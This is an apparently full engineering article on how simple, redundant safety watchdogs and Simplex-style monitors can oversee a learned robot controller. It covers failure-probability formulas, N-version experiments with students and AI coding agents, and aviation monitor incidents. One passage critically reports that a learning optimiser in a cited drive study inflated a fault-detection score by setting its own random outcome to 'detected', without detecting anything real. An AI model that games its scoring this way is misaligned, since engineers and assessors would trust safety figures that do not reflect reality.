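A second channel lowers the average probability of failure on demand. For a single channel, let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the channel is tested, and let T be the time between tests. The probability that the channel has failed by time *t* after the last test is about λ*t*. This rises steadily from zero to λT, so its average is λT/2. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test (8,760 hours), the average is 4.4 × 10⁻³, or about one missed trip in 230 demands.

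If two channels fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time *t* is (λ*t*)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the year. Multiplying the two channels' average probabilities gives (λT)²/4, which is too low because both probabilities are highest at the same time, late in the year.

Some failures also affect every channel at once, and β is the share of failures with such a common cause. The following formulas are simplified from the general equation for any M and N in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015). They ignore repair time and assume that the yearly test finds every hidden failure. The last column assumes that each of the 100 robots needs one real trip a year.

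| Arrangement | Average failure probability | With β = 10% | Missed trips in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | One every 2.3 years |
| One-out-of-two | ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | One every 22 years |
| Two-out-of-two | (1 − β)λT + βλT/2 | 8.3 × 10⁻³ | One every 1.2 years |
| Two-out-of-three | ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | One every 20 years |

In the one-out-of-two arrangement, independent failures contribute only 0.2 × 10⁻⁴. The other 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 95% of the total, comes from common causes. A third watchdog that could also stop the robot on its own would therefore reduce the total by less than 5%. Halving β to 5% would reduce it by almost half, to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Once there are two channels, designers gain more from separating supplies, clocks and sensors than from adding more channels.

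The 10% value for β is an assumption. Brissaud and Oliveira use 5% and 10% for hidden failures in their examples, and the right figure for a particular robot could differ. Their results also depend heavily on the quality of the parts and tests. With good parts and two tests a year, adding a second channel reduces the failure probability from 7.4 × 10⁻³ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 17. With poorer parts and a yearly test that misses 30% of hidden failures, adding the channel reduces it from 0.12 to 0.028, a factor of about four.

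Failures that the tests miss can remain for the life of the machine, so they build up. In the good single-channel example, the half-yearly tests miss a tenth of the hidden failures, and over eight years that tenth accounts for nearly two thirds of the failure probability.

Frequent tests can reduce the probability of failure about as much as a second channel. Suppose the single watchdog tests itself every eight hours and finds 90% of its hidden failures, and the yearly test finds the rest. Its failure probability is then about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, slightly lower than that of two channels with only a yearly test. Opening the contactor at the start of each shift would reveal a weld but not a speed sensor that reads too low, so finding 90% of hidden failures would require other tests as well.

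### How standards weigh simplicity against redundancy

ISO 13849-1 sorts controls into categories based partly on their structure. A designer can use a single channel of well-tried parts, add regular tests to a single channel, or use two channels. Each successive option can support a higher Performance Level if the parts are reliable enough.

IEC 61508 distinguishes Type A parts, which are simple enough for engineers to know all the ways they fail, from Type B parts, such as microprocessors. Type B parts must meet stricter conditions for the same Safety Integrity Level (SIL). This favours a watchdog built from relays, but the digital signature checks described earlier need a processor.

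Higher levels also cost more. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) uses three sets of cost estimates, in which going from SIL 2 to SIL 3 multiplies software development costs by 1.4, 1.7 or 2.3. When software of different levels shares a processor, IEC 61508 requires all of it to meet the highest level unless the developers show that the parts are independent. If the watchdog ran on the robot's main processor without certified separation, the learned controller would have to meet the watchdog's level too, which is hardly realistic. Putting the watchdog on a separate circuit board avoids this.

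### Two channels in a motor drive

Hasrat, Kang and Graulund (2025), in *Safe Failure Fraction Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems*, describe the two-channel Safe Torque Off function in a drive made by Danfoss, where one of them works. Each channel has its own input. While the input has voltage, a pulse generator turns it into an alternating signal. Further circuits convert that signal back to direct current, which holds a switch closed. If the signal freezes, the switch should open, for the same reason that the watchdog's coil loses power when its alternating signal freezes. Each switch supplies one of two power blocks that keep the motor running.

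A separate diagnostic block monitors both channels. If it finds a fault, it opens both switches and alerts the operator, who must inspect the drive, resolve the fault and confirm that the system is ready. The drive already has much of the watchdog's trip and approval sequence, but it monitors its own circuits and has no information about where the robot is going.

Hasrat and colleagues modelled the drive as a set of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. They checked twelve properties with a program called UPPAAL STRATEGO, and all gave the intended result. For example, the motor is never on while Safe Torque Off is active, and it stops within 28 milliseconds of the diagnostic block starting a shutdown. The warehouse robot would travel 4.2 cm in that time. The researchers limited this part of the study to 100 minutes of simulated operation to keep the number of states manageable.

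The study did not verify that either channel can stop the motor alone, which is the main reason to have two. None of its twelve properties covers the case where only one channel switches off. One is that the motor turns on when both power blocks are active, and another is that it turns off when both are inactive. In the model, the motor shuts down after both blocks have sent an off signal.

The researchers also tried to raise the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are either harmless or dangerous but detected. The drive needs at least 90% to meet its SIL 3 requirement. They left harmless failures out of the calculation. Without optimisation, the model detected 185 dangerous faults and missed 196, or 48.5% detected. With reinforcement learning, a method that improves choices by trial and error, it detected 290 and missed 29, or 90.9% detected.

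These figures are weak evidence about the real drive. In the model, a random choice between 0 and 1 determines whether the diagnostic block notices a fault, which explains the result near 50%. During optimisation, the learning program made that choice instead, so it could raise the score by choosing "detected" more often, without any new sensor or test that would detect a fault in an actual circuit. The scoring rule also penalised results above 90% as much as results below it, which probably explains why the score settled so close to the target.

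### A checker or a complete duplicate?

A designer can also duplicate the controller and compare the results. The design tool *SafeDSE* compares this option with a doer and checker, the arrangement in Koopman's override argument. For each function in a program, the tool selects a safety arrangement, the processor cores to run it on, and a schedule.

| Arrangement | Added parts | Levels | Faults covered | After a fault |
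|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doer with one high-level checker | A checker | SIL 3 | Random hardware faults | Stops |
| Doer with two checkers that also check each other | Two checkers | SIL 3–4 | Random and some systematic faults | Stops |
| Matching pair | A full duplicate | SIL 3–4 | Random and some systematic faults | Stops |
| Two matching pairs | Three full duplicates | SIL 3–4 | Random hardware faults | Continues |
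| Three versions with a voter | Two further versions and a voter | SIL 3–4 | Random and some systematic faults | Continues |

Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki call the matching pair "2-of-2" because it runs only while both channels agree. In the notation used above, it is one-out-of-two because either channel can stop it. A buyer who confused the two conventions could choose the arrangement with the highest failure probability of the four.

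Where the parts run matters as much as how many there are. A checker that runs on the same processor core as the doer covers only systematic faults. It must run on a different core to cover random hardware faults in the doer's core.

The researchers compared the tool with simple rules that choose an arrangement before deciding where to run it. They used nine test cases, most based on a speech-processing program and one on an image filter. Six contained a SIL 3 function for which some rules always chose the matching pair. In these cases, the shortest possible time between results under those rules was 1.45 to 1.55 times the best achievable. The main channel had to wait for its duplicate's verdict before starting the next round, so both running times counted. The researchers assumed that a checker took only 30% as long as the function it checked. When they allowed two rounds for the reaction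 to a fault, the difference disappeared.

Suppose the robot's controller took 50 ms for each calculation and then had to wait for an equally fast processor to repeat it. Each round would take 100 ms, during which the robot would travel 15 cm at top speed. The watchdog avoids this delay because it monitors the robot while the controller keeps working, and cuts the power if necessary.

No rule that fixed the arrangement in advance always met the time limits at the lowest cost. Under different pricing assumptions, however, two of the rules matched the tool's best result in every case. The prices were illustrative, and *SafeDSE* calculates no failure rates, so the results show that full duplication can add a lot of time, but not that a checker prevents more accidents.

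A matching pair also works only if two correct channels produce nearly the same output. Two learned controllers could produce different outputs when both are right, for example if one passes a pallet on the left and the other on the right, and comparing them would then stop the robot unnecessarily. The watchdog's output is easier to compare because it is only yes or no, and two watchdogs with the same limits should nearly always produce the same one.

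*SafeDSE* covers only some systematic faults. Running the channels on different processors will not help if they all have the same mistake in their application software. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki exclude such mistakes from their fault model because defending against them requires separately developed software, which their tool does not provide.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and a voter takes the majority result. If the programs fail independently, the probability that two are wrong at once is tiny. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs do fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They suspected that people make the same mistakes even when they work apart.

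They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, different for each student so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

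Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of tests with two or more failures would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data.

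Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Using that pair in a voter or comparison would have gained very little.

Some shared mistakes came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line with the reference point in the middle. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes more readily than common ones. They do not blame the specification, which an earlier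 experiment had helped to correct.

Diversity still helped. According to the published failure counts, the average program failed 702 times in a million tests, while an average pair failed together 13 times. So a system that gave a wrong result only when both programs failed would be at least 54 times as reliable as the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, an average pair would have failed together about 0.4 times, and the improvement would have been more than a thousandfold. The main danger is claiming the larger figure in a safety calculation, especially since nobody can tell in advance whether two programs will behave like an average pair or like the pair that shared 323 failures.

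Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs, 23 in each of three programming languages, and 21 of the 69 failed the acceptance test. According to Shape of Code, joint failures among the Pascal programs would be expected on 6 tests if failures were independent, but they occurred on 426. The expected and actual figures were 57 and 424 for Python, and 6 and 424 for Rust. Coding agents make it easy to produce more versions, but the mistakes in those versions evidently aren't independent.

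Both experiments used the same small problem. The 1986 programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other programs and does not mean that N-version programming never works. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they say their hypothesis concerned only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. It did not cover whether spending the same money on one better program would achieve more.

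### What this means for diverse hardware

The experiment gives no value of β for two different contactors or processors. Much hardware fails through wear, which does not affect software, and separate parts can wear out at different times. But hardware also has design faults, which identical copies share. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), complete independence "rarely, if ever, occurs in practice", and complicated redundant structures add failures of their own.

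Airbus used diverse software and diverse processors on the A320 family. Boeing used diverse processors on the 777 but decided against diverse software, because keeping the programming teams apart would have restricted their communication with the system engineers. That communication helps to find mistakes in the requirements that every version would otherwise share.

Even identical software can help if the copies run in slightly different conditions. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The pair tolerated 82% of failures caused by software, since many occurred only in internal states that the two machines did not share. A second copy would not protect against a wrong speed limit, because both copies would apply it in every state.

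Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for ways their channels could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the channels different. They mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. On the warehouse robot, two contactors from different manufacturers could still weld shut in the same current surge. A contactor and the drive's Safe Torque Off input remove power in different ways, so a surge is less likely to disable both.

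### Two watchdogs

Designers can combine simplicity and redundancy by using a simple watchdog as one channel of a redundant architecture. On the warehouse robot, one watchdog could control the contactor and a second could control the Safe Torque Off input, each with its own wheel sensor and regulator. Either could trip on its own, and both would have to permit the release of actuator power. The second could use relays or a different processor, and another engineer could write its specification from a new survey of the warehouse.

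Duplicating the watchdog complicates the release logic. Each watchdog has four states, so the pair has 16 combinations, including some where only one has tripped. If one trips, the other should trip too. Otherwise, the tripped watchdog could later pass its own checks and restore power while the other had never left "running". The link between them should only be able to cause a trip, so that a fault in one watchdog cannot prevent the other from acting.

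The supervisor should still need to press only one approval button, with a separate contact for each watchdog. A lamp on each watchdog would show which had tripped first. If the same watchdog kept tripping alone, a technician would know where to look for the fault.

Two watchdogs that measure only speed still miss the same hazards, such as the occupied ladder in the robot's path. Preventing that collision would require a watchdog that can detect the ladder, not a third speed monitor.

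## Why might a simple watchdog be easier to trust?

A watchdog that could recognise the ladder would need better sensors and a lot of software to interpret them, so its designers need to know what they would lose by giving up simplicity. The textbook chapter *Simplicity* quotes the US National Academies, which recommended "a serious and sustained commitment to simplicity" as a key to dependable software at reasonable cost. Engineers give three arguments for this advice: a simple program gets more development effort for its size, a simple device may contain no design faults, and people can check everything a simple device can do.

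### Complexity and budget

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made the argument about effort in *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001). He questioned the common belief that diverse software is robust software. Lecture slides based on his work, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, start from three premises:

1. Other things being equal, a more complex program is harder to make reliable.
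2. Developers fix the obvious bugs quickly, but the last few are much harder to find.
3. Every project has a finite budget.

Suppose the failure rate is kC/E, where C is complexity, E is development effort and k is a constant. Halving the failure rate then takes twice the effort, and halving it again takes four times the original effort, which fits the premise about the last few bugs. If failures occur at random at this rate, the probability of running for a time t without one is R = e^(−kCt/E). Choosing units so that k and t are both 1 gives R = e^(−C/E).

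At C/E = 0.1, a single version has a reliability of e^(−0.1) = 0.905. If three voting versions split the same total effort equally, C/E rises to 0.3 for each version, and its reliability *r* falls to 0.741. The system works when at least two versions work, which has a probability of r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 0.833, so it is less reliable than the single version.

The developers could instead spend half the budget on a core that does only what safety requires and is a fifth as complex. Its ratio is 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04, which gives a reliability of 0.961. The complex program gets the other half, and its reliability drops to 0.819. On the warehouse robot, the controller would fail about twice as often as it would with the whole budget, but the watchdog could stop it.

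These results depend heavily on the budget. If each of the three versions gets the full original budget, voting reaches 0.975 and beats the simple core. But the project then costs three times as much, and with that much money the developers could also improve the core. The table compares the designs at equal total cost.

| Design | Total budget E | Total budget 3E | Total budget 10E |
|---|---|---|---|
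| One version | 0.905 | 0.967 | 0.990 |
| Three voting versions | 0.833 | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| Simple core with half the budget | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

The slides' conclusion that diversity "does not win" holds, by their own formula, only for fairly unreliable software. Once C/E is below about 0.045, where a single version is about 96% reliable, three versions sharing a budget do better than one. With ten times the budget, they also do better than the simple core.

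However, the voting figures assume that the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicts. If a tenth of each version's failures affected all three, voting would reach only 0.995 with the largest budget, and the core's figure would again be slightly higher.

The formula is also open to doubt, because complexity and effort have no agreed units and other formulas fit the premises equally well. If the failure rate fell only with the square root of effort, three versions sharing the original budget would reach 0.932 and beat the single version, while the core would reach 0.972. Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, argue that people cannot rationally settle the choice between diverse versions and one better-engineered version until they agree on how to estimate the benefit of diversity.

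The simple core comes first or a close second under all these assumptions, mainly because it has only a fifth of the complexity in the example. The argument therefore works for a safety function this simple. Enforcing a speed limit is far less than a fifth as complex as a learned controller, but recognising ladders is not.

### The Simplex architecture

A simple core is of little use if it has to replace the complex program. The University of Illinois slides show how to keep both, with the example of Joe, a student who must write a sorting program. He can certainly write a correct slow program, but has only a 50% chance of getting a fast one right. A correct fast program earns an A, a correct slow one earns a B, and an incorrect one fails.

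Joe's best plan is to run the fast program, check the result, and run the slow program if the check fails. He then gets at least a B, provided the check is good enough. The check must do more than confirm that the list is in order, because a faulty program could throw away half the entries and sort the rest correctly.

The Simplex architecture applies this plan to machines. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. They used it with learned controllers on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback helped prevent faults caused by the learned controllers.

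The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "admissible" if it meets all safety limits, and "recoverable" if the safe controller can also keep the machine safe from there indefinitely. If the warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at 1.5 m/s, its state is admissible until it touches the wall, but recoverable only while the wall is farther away than its braking distance of 75 cm. The robot travels another 7.5 cm between checks if the monitor checks every 50 ms, so the monitor should act at 82.5 cm. It would have to act even earlier to allow for the time the brakes take to close.

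The watchdog is a very small Simplex system whose safe controller is a set of spring-applied brakes. Nesti and colleagues' monitor returns control to the learned controller once its checks indicate that this is safe, while the watchdog also waits for a person before resuming.

Simplex protects the machine only if the monitor and the safe controller run in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes one of them. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts both on a separate configurable chip. Nesti and colleagues keep everything on one chip to save space, weight and power, and isolate the two from the rest of the software with a hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. An assessor then has to trust the hypervisor as well, which isn't necessary with a watchdog on its own circuit board.

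### A device that may have no design faults

In Sha's model, a simple program is less likely to fail than a complex one, but it can still fail. A sufficiently simple device might never fail from a design fault, and *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how engineers could use that possibility in a safety calculation.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that this code was free of faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in a thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so its designers might have been able to claim that it had no design faults. A regulator would hardly accept that claim as certain, but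 might accept it as probably true.

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it operated. Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The bound follows in four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
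2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. Knowing that B has a fault somewhere does not change the probability that A fails on this particular demand. The probability that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore *p*A × *p*B.

With *p*A = 10⁻³ and *p*B = 10⁻², the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵.

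Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels this way, because both tend to fail on the same difficult demands. B's imperfection, however, is a property of the whole device and does not vary from one demand to the next.

The bound holds only under certain conditions:

- Either channel can bring the machine to a safe state alone, and the two share almost no mechanism.
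- The designers have identified the right critical failures.
- Engineers account for hardware breakdowns separately, since the bound covers only design faults.
- An assessor's doubts about A are independent of their doubts about B.

The last condition is hard to meet. An assessor who sees A fail a test may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so trust B less. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues write in a later paper, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, that an assessor's beliefs about the two numbers will not be independent. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance for anything that could affect both channels. They suggest 10⁻⁵, a limit that British nuclear assessors use for common causes, which brings the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both *p*A and *p*B to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the allowance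 would keep the total just above 10⁻⁵.

Suppose the warehouse robots have a complex obstacle-stopping system as channel A and the watchdog as channel B, and that both cover the same hazards. The fleet of 100 robots has 100 real demands a year. Channel A alone would miss one every ten years on average. With the watchdog added, and allowing for common causes, the robots would miss one every 500 years on average.

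The average can mislead because every robot has the same watchdog design. Leaving common causes aside, there is a 99% chance that the design is perfect and misses nothing, and a 1% chance that it has a fault. In the worst case, a faulty design adds no protection and the fleet still misses a demand every ten years. Buying more robots with the same watchdog would not spread this risk.

### Where the probability of perfection comes from

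The value of *p*B is the weakest part of the argument. Engineers can support *p*A with random tests that reflect real use. For example, 3,000 such tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻³. But no number of tests can show that a device has no faults. *p*B is therefore a degree of belief, which an assessor bases on a precise specification, a proof that the design meets it, and tests without failures.

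Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible and use the most cautious one in their example, but they admit that "we really have little idea what values might be assessed in practice". A single failure during the final tests invalidates the claim of perfection. The developers must then replace the whole channel rather than fix the bug and keep the old value.

A good track record could make a watchdog easier to trust. According to Littlewood and Rushby, experience with aircraft software that met the strictest standards supports very small probabilities of imperfection. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops a way to use operating experience from similar earlier systems. A manufacturer whose last ten watchdog models had shown no design faults would have some evidence that the eleventh has none, but would have to justify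 calling the models similar.

Another approach, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, avoids assuming that beliefs are independent by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. An assessor might be 95% confident that *p*A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*B is too. The claims multiply to 10⁻⁸ and the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This represents the uncertainty better, but 85% confidence may not satisfy a regulator.

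### Needless trips

Littlewood and Rushby also analyse a monitor that watches a working system, which is closer to the watchdog's role. The rate of missed violations is at most the rate at which the working system breaks a limit, multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for shared parts such as a common sensor. Suppose the warehouse robot's controller exceeds the speed limit once every 1,000 hours and the watchdog has a 10⁻³ probability of being imperfect. Before the allowance for shared parts, missed violations then occur at most once in a million hours on average, which matches the weaker end of PL d.

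A monitor can also trip needlessly, without any dangerous fault in the controller. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat imperfection that causes needless trips separately. If such a trip could have serious consequences, they suggest that the probability of this kind of imperfection may need to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely trip by mistake. For a robot that can stop anywhere on a level floor, 10⁻³ might be enough.

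If the 5,000 false trips a year in the earlier fleet example come from delayed messages, dirty sensors and tight limits, even a perfect watchdog would do little to reduce them, because it would be tripping as its designers specified.

### Checking every state

According to *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), which uses Simplex on drones, engineers can test a simple safety controller exhaustively. If they can list every state and input of the watchdog and confirm that it responds correctly to each, its logic has no faults that their specification would reveal. This would be strong evidence that *p*B is low.

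With all the checks described earlier, the release logic has 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 combinations of state and input, not counting timing. Suppose the watchdog counts the 30-second expiry in hundredths of a second (3,000 values) and the 100 ms heartbeat limit in milliseconds (100 values), and remembers whether each of the two buttons was pressed a moment ago (four combinations). It then has up to 4 × 3,000 × 100 × 4 = 4.8 million internal states, which combine with the 4,096 inputs to make about 20 billion cases.

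A test rig that tried one case per second would need more than 600 years to try every case. A computer that checked a model of the logic at a million cases per second would finish in under six hours. Exhaustive checking is therefore realistic for a model of the watchdog's logic, but not for the finished device.

Adding a speed reading with 256 possible values would stretch the six hours to almost two months. Engineers can avoid this by checking the speed comparison separately. The comparison has no memory, so 256 cases cover it. It passes only "too fast" or "not too fast" to the rest of the logic, which doubles the number of cases there.

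No such method makes a learned controller's possible inputs few enough to check one by one. Even a 20 × 20 image with only black or white pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹²⁰. A real camera produces far larger images in colour, and the controller's output may also depend on earlier images.

Nobody checks a pocket calculator by trying every sum, so counting inputs may seem an unfair comparison. Nesti and colleagues mention research that aims to prove properties of neural networks formally, which need not involve going through the inputs one by one. But such a proof needs an exact statement of the property. "The contactor stays open until someone has pressed the approval button" is easy to express in terms of states and inputs. Nobody has a formula for which images contain a person, so "The robot never drives towards a person" is hard to express in this way.

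The check on the watchdog can also miss faults, because the real device could differ from the model through a wrong timer setting or an error in the program that translates the code for the chip. Engineers still have to test the hardware, and an assessor should set *p*B higher if the analysis covered only an abstract design.

### Assurance levels in aviation

Aircraft designers can use a simple monitor to reduce the amount of software that has to meet the strictest standard. Civil aviation has five Development Assurance Levels, A to E, which set how rigorous development must be. Level A, the strictest, applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

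Regulators expect each catastrophic type of failure to occur less than once in 10⁹ flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby explain this figure with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If ten systems each have ten potentially catastrophic types of failure, each of those 100 types can occur no more than about once in 10⁹ hours if none is to be expected in the fleet's lifetime.

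*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical arrangement with a simple monitor at level A and the complex function at level C. A dangerous output reaches the aircraft only if the complex function malfunctions and the monitor misses it. Most of the code is in the complex function, so developing it to the lower level saves a lot of work. The arrangement assumes that losing the function is less serious than getting a wrong output from it, because the monitor protects the aircraft by disconnecting the function or marking its output as invalid. This is true of a warehouse robot on a flat floor.

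Fenn and colleagues warn that simple range checks may not reveal whether a learned function's output is safe in its context, but additional checks make the monitor more complex and harder to verify. Level C is still a demanding standard, and they say there is no agreed way to demonstrate the assurance of a learned component or determine its failure rate.

Littlewood and Rushby's calculation multiplies *p*B by that failure rate, so a small *p*B is not enough if the rate is unknown. The warehouse operator could estimate the rate from the watchdog's records. If the watchdog recorded 500 real speed violations in the fleet's 500,000 hours a year, the rate would be one in 1,000 hours. But the count would include only violations that the watchdog can detect, and each controller update could change the rate.

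### Perfect enforcement of the wrong rule

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. As Littlewood and Rushby recount, a monitor was checking whether data from one of the aircraft's data links was plausible. Its designers had treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty link. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset of the link, which blanked the displays. The monitor had met its requirement, so a proof of its code would have found nothing wrong.

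An exhaustively checked watchdog could be wrong in the same way. If its designers calculated the speed limit for an empty robot, every watchdog in the fleet will flawlessly enforce a limit that is too high for a loaded one. Littlewood and Rushby do not extend the idea of perfection to the choice of limit, because a limit can suit some situations better than others. A designer can therefore claim at most that the watchdog enforces its rules perfectly, and needs separate evidence that those rules prevent accidents.

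Some rules are worse than others because they make the checker's warning depend on the state of the system it is checking, as in Koopman's command override. On 8 February 2005, for example, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault had kept the control computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could give a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

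Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have given a much earlier warning and probably few false ones. They recommend taking the monitor's rules from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole machine is safe, because the controller's own specification may contain the mistake that the monitor needs to detect. For the warehouse robot, "can stop before the nearest obstacle" is a better rule than "follows the commanded speed", because a robot moving at the commanded speed can still hit a wall.

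### Safe behaviour that simple rules forbid

Koopman describes an inherent trade-off between simplicity and permissiveness, the share of the machine's safe behaviour that the watchdog allows. For example, the 50 cm rule stops the robot at a gap with 40 cm to spare on either side. If a quarter of the warehouse's aisles are that narrow, the robot cannot use any of those aisles.

The designers could make the required clearance depend on speed, for example 10 cm plus 25 cm for each metre per second. The robot would need 47.5 cm at top speed but only 40 cm at 1.2 m/s, so it could use the narrow aisles by slowing down slightly. The watchdog would have to compare two numbers. If each has 256 possible values, a computer can check all 65,536 cases in a fraction of a second. Justifying the 25 cm figure is more work, because that figure depends on how far the robot could swerve before it stopped.

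The next improvement would make the watchdog much harder to check. The robot can safely pass closer to a shelf than to a person, so the designers might want a smaller clearance for shelves. The watchdog would then have to tell shelves from people, and nobody could count its cases any more. A more permissive rule adds little to check as long as it uses a few measured numbers, but it adds far more once it requires recognising objects.

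Researchers have made similar trade-offs in Simplex systems. A sudden switch between controllers can be rough, so *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) blends their outputs and uses reinforcement learning to set the proportions. This makes the transition gentler, but part of the safety decision is also learned, which weakens the reason for having a simple monitor.

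A safer way to reduce needless interventions is to send information from the safe side to the complex one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites Neural Simplex, an earlier design in which the safe controller sends limited information to the complex one for this purpose. The warehouse robot's watchdog could send its clearance rule to the controller, which would then slow the robot to 1.2 m/s before it enters a narrow aisle. This does not create an override, because the controller sends nothing back that could relax the rule. It prevents watchdog trips that the controller could have avoided, but the robot still cannot enter an aisle that the rule forbids at every speed.

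### Where the complexity goes

The warehouse stays just as complex when its watchdog is simple. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, by Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, distinguishes the complexity of a problem from the complexity of the program that solves it. The watchdog's designers can shorten the program, but people still step out from behind shelves, loads vary, and floors get wet. Something or someone else has to deal with whatever the watchdog does not.

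Some of the complexity moves into sensors, such as the scanner behind the "area clear" input. Littlewood and Rushby warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even when the channels that use it are diverse. They mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor method of filtering false spikes out of the data on the wing's angle to the airflow. The filtering software had no diverse backup.

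A simpler watchdog can rely more on procedures. If it has no weight sensor, its speed limit is right only as long as nobody loads more than 200 kg. A sign on the wall stating the load limit then replaces the sensor and a few lines of code, and the watchdog works as intended only if everyone obeys the sign.

Moving complexity can still be worthwhile if someone else has already checked the component that takes it on, as with a certified scanner, or if a small monitor can check the result, as in certified control. Moving it to the approving supervisor is the worst choice, because nobody can test her exhaustively and her attention varies over a shift.

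## What does the evidence say about simple monitors?

Most arguments for a simple watchdog are calculations, and evidence from real or simulated machines varies in strength. An experiment that runs the same machine with and without a monitor can show how much harm the monitor prevents. A verification case study can show whether engineers find mistakes in a small design, but not how often those mistakes would have hurt anyone. Operating records come from real use but usually lack a comparison case, and regulators' decisions show what experienced people believe.

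### A better driver with a less effective monitor

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found that the share of hazards a watchdog misses can change a lot as developers improve the controller, at least in a simulated car. The accident rate is the rate at which the controller creates hazards, multiplied by the share that the watchdog misses. A controller that creates fewer hazards therefore makes the machine safer only if that share doesn't rise enough to cancel the gain, so the watchdog may need to be reassessed when the controller changes.

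A single neural network drove the car. The researchers saved it at five stages of training, called C1 to C5. The monitor had no learned parts and stayed the same throughout. It compared successive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an obstacle, and triggered emergency braking when the obstacle was too close.

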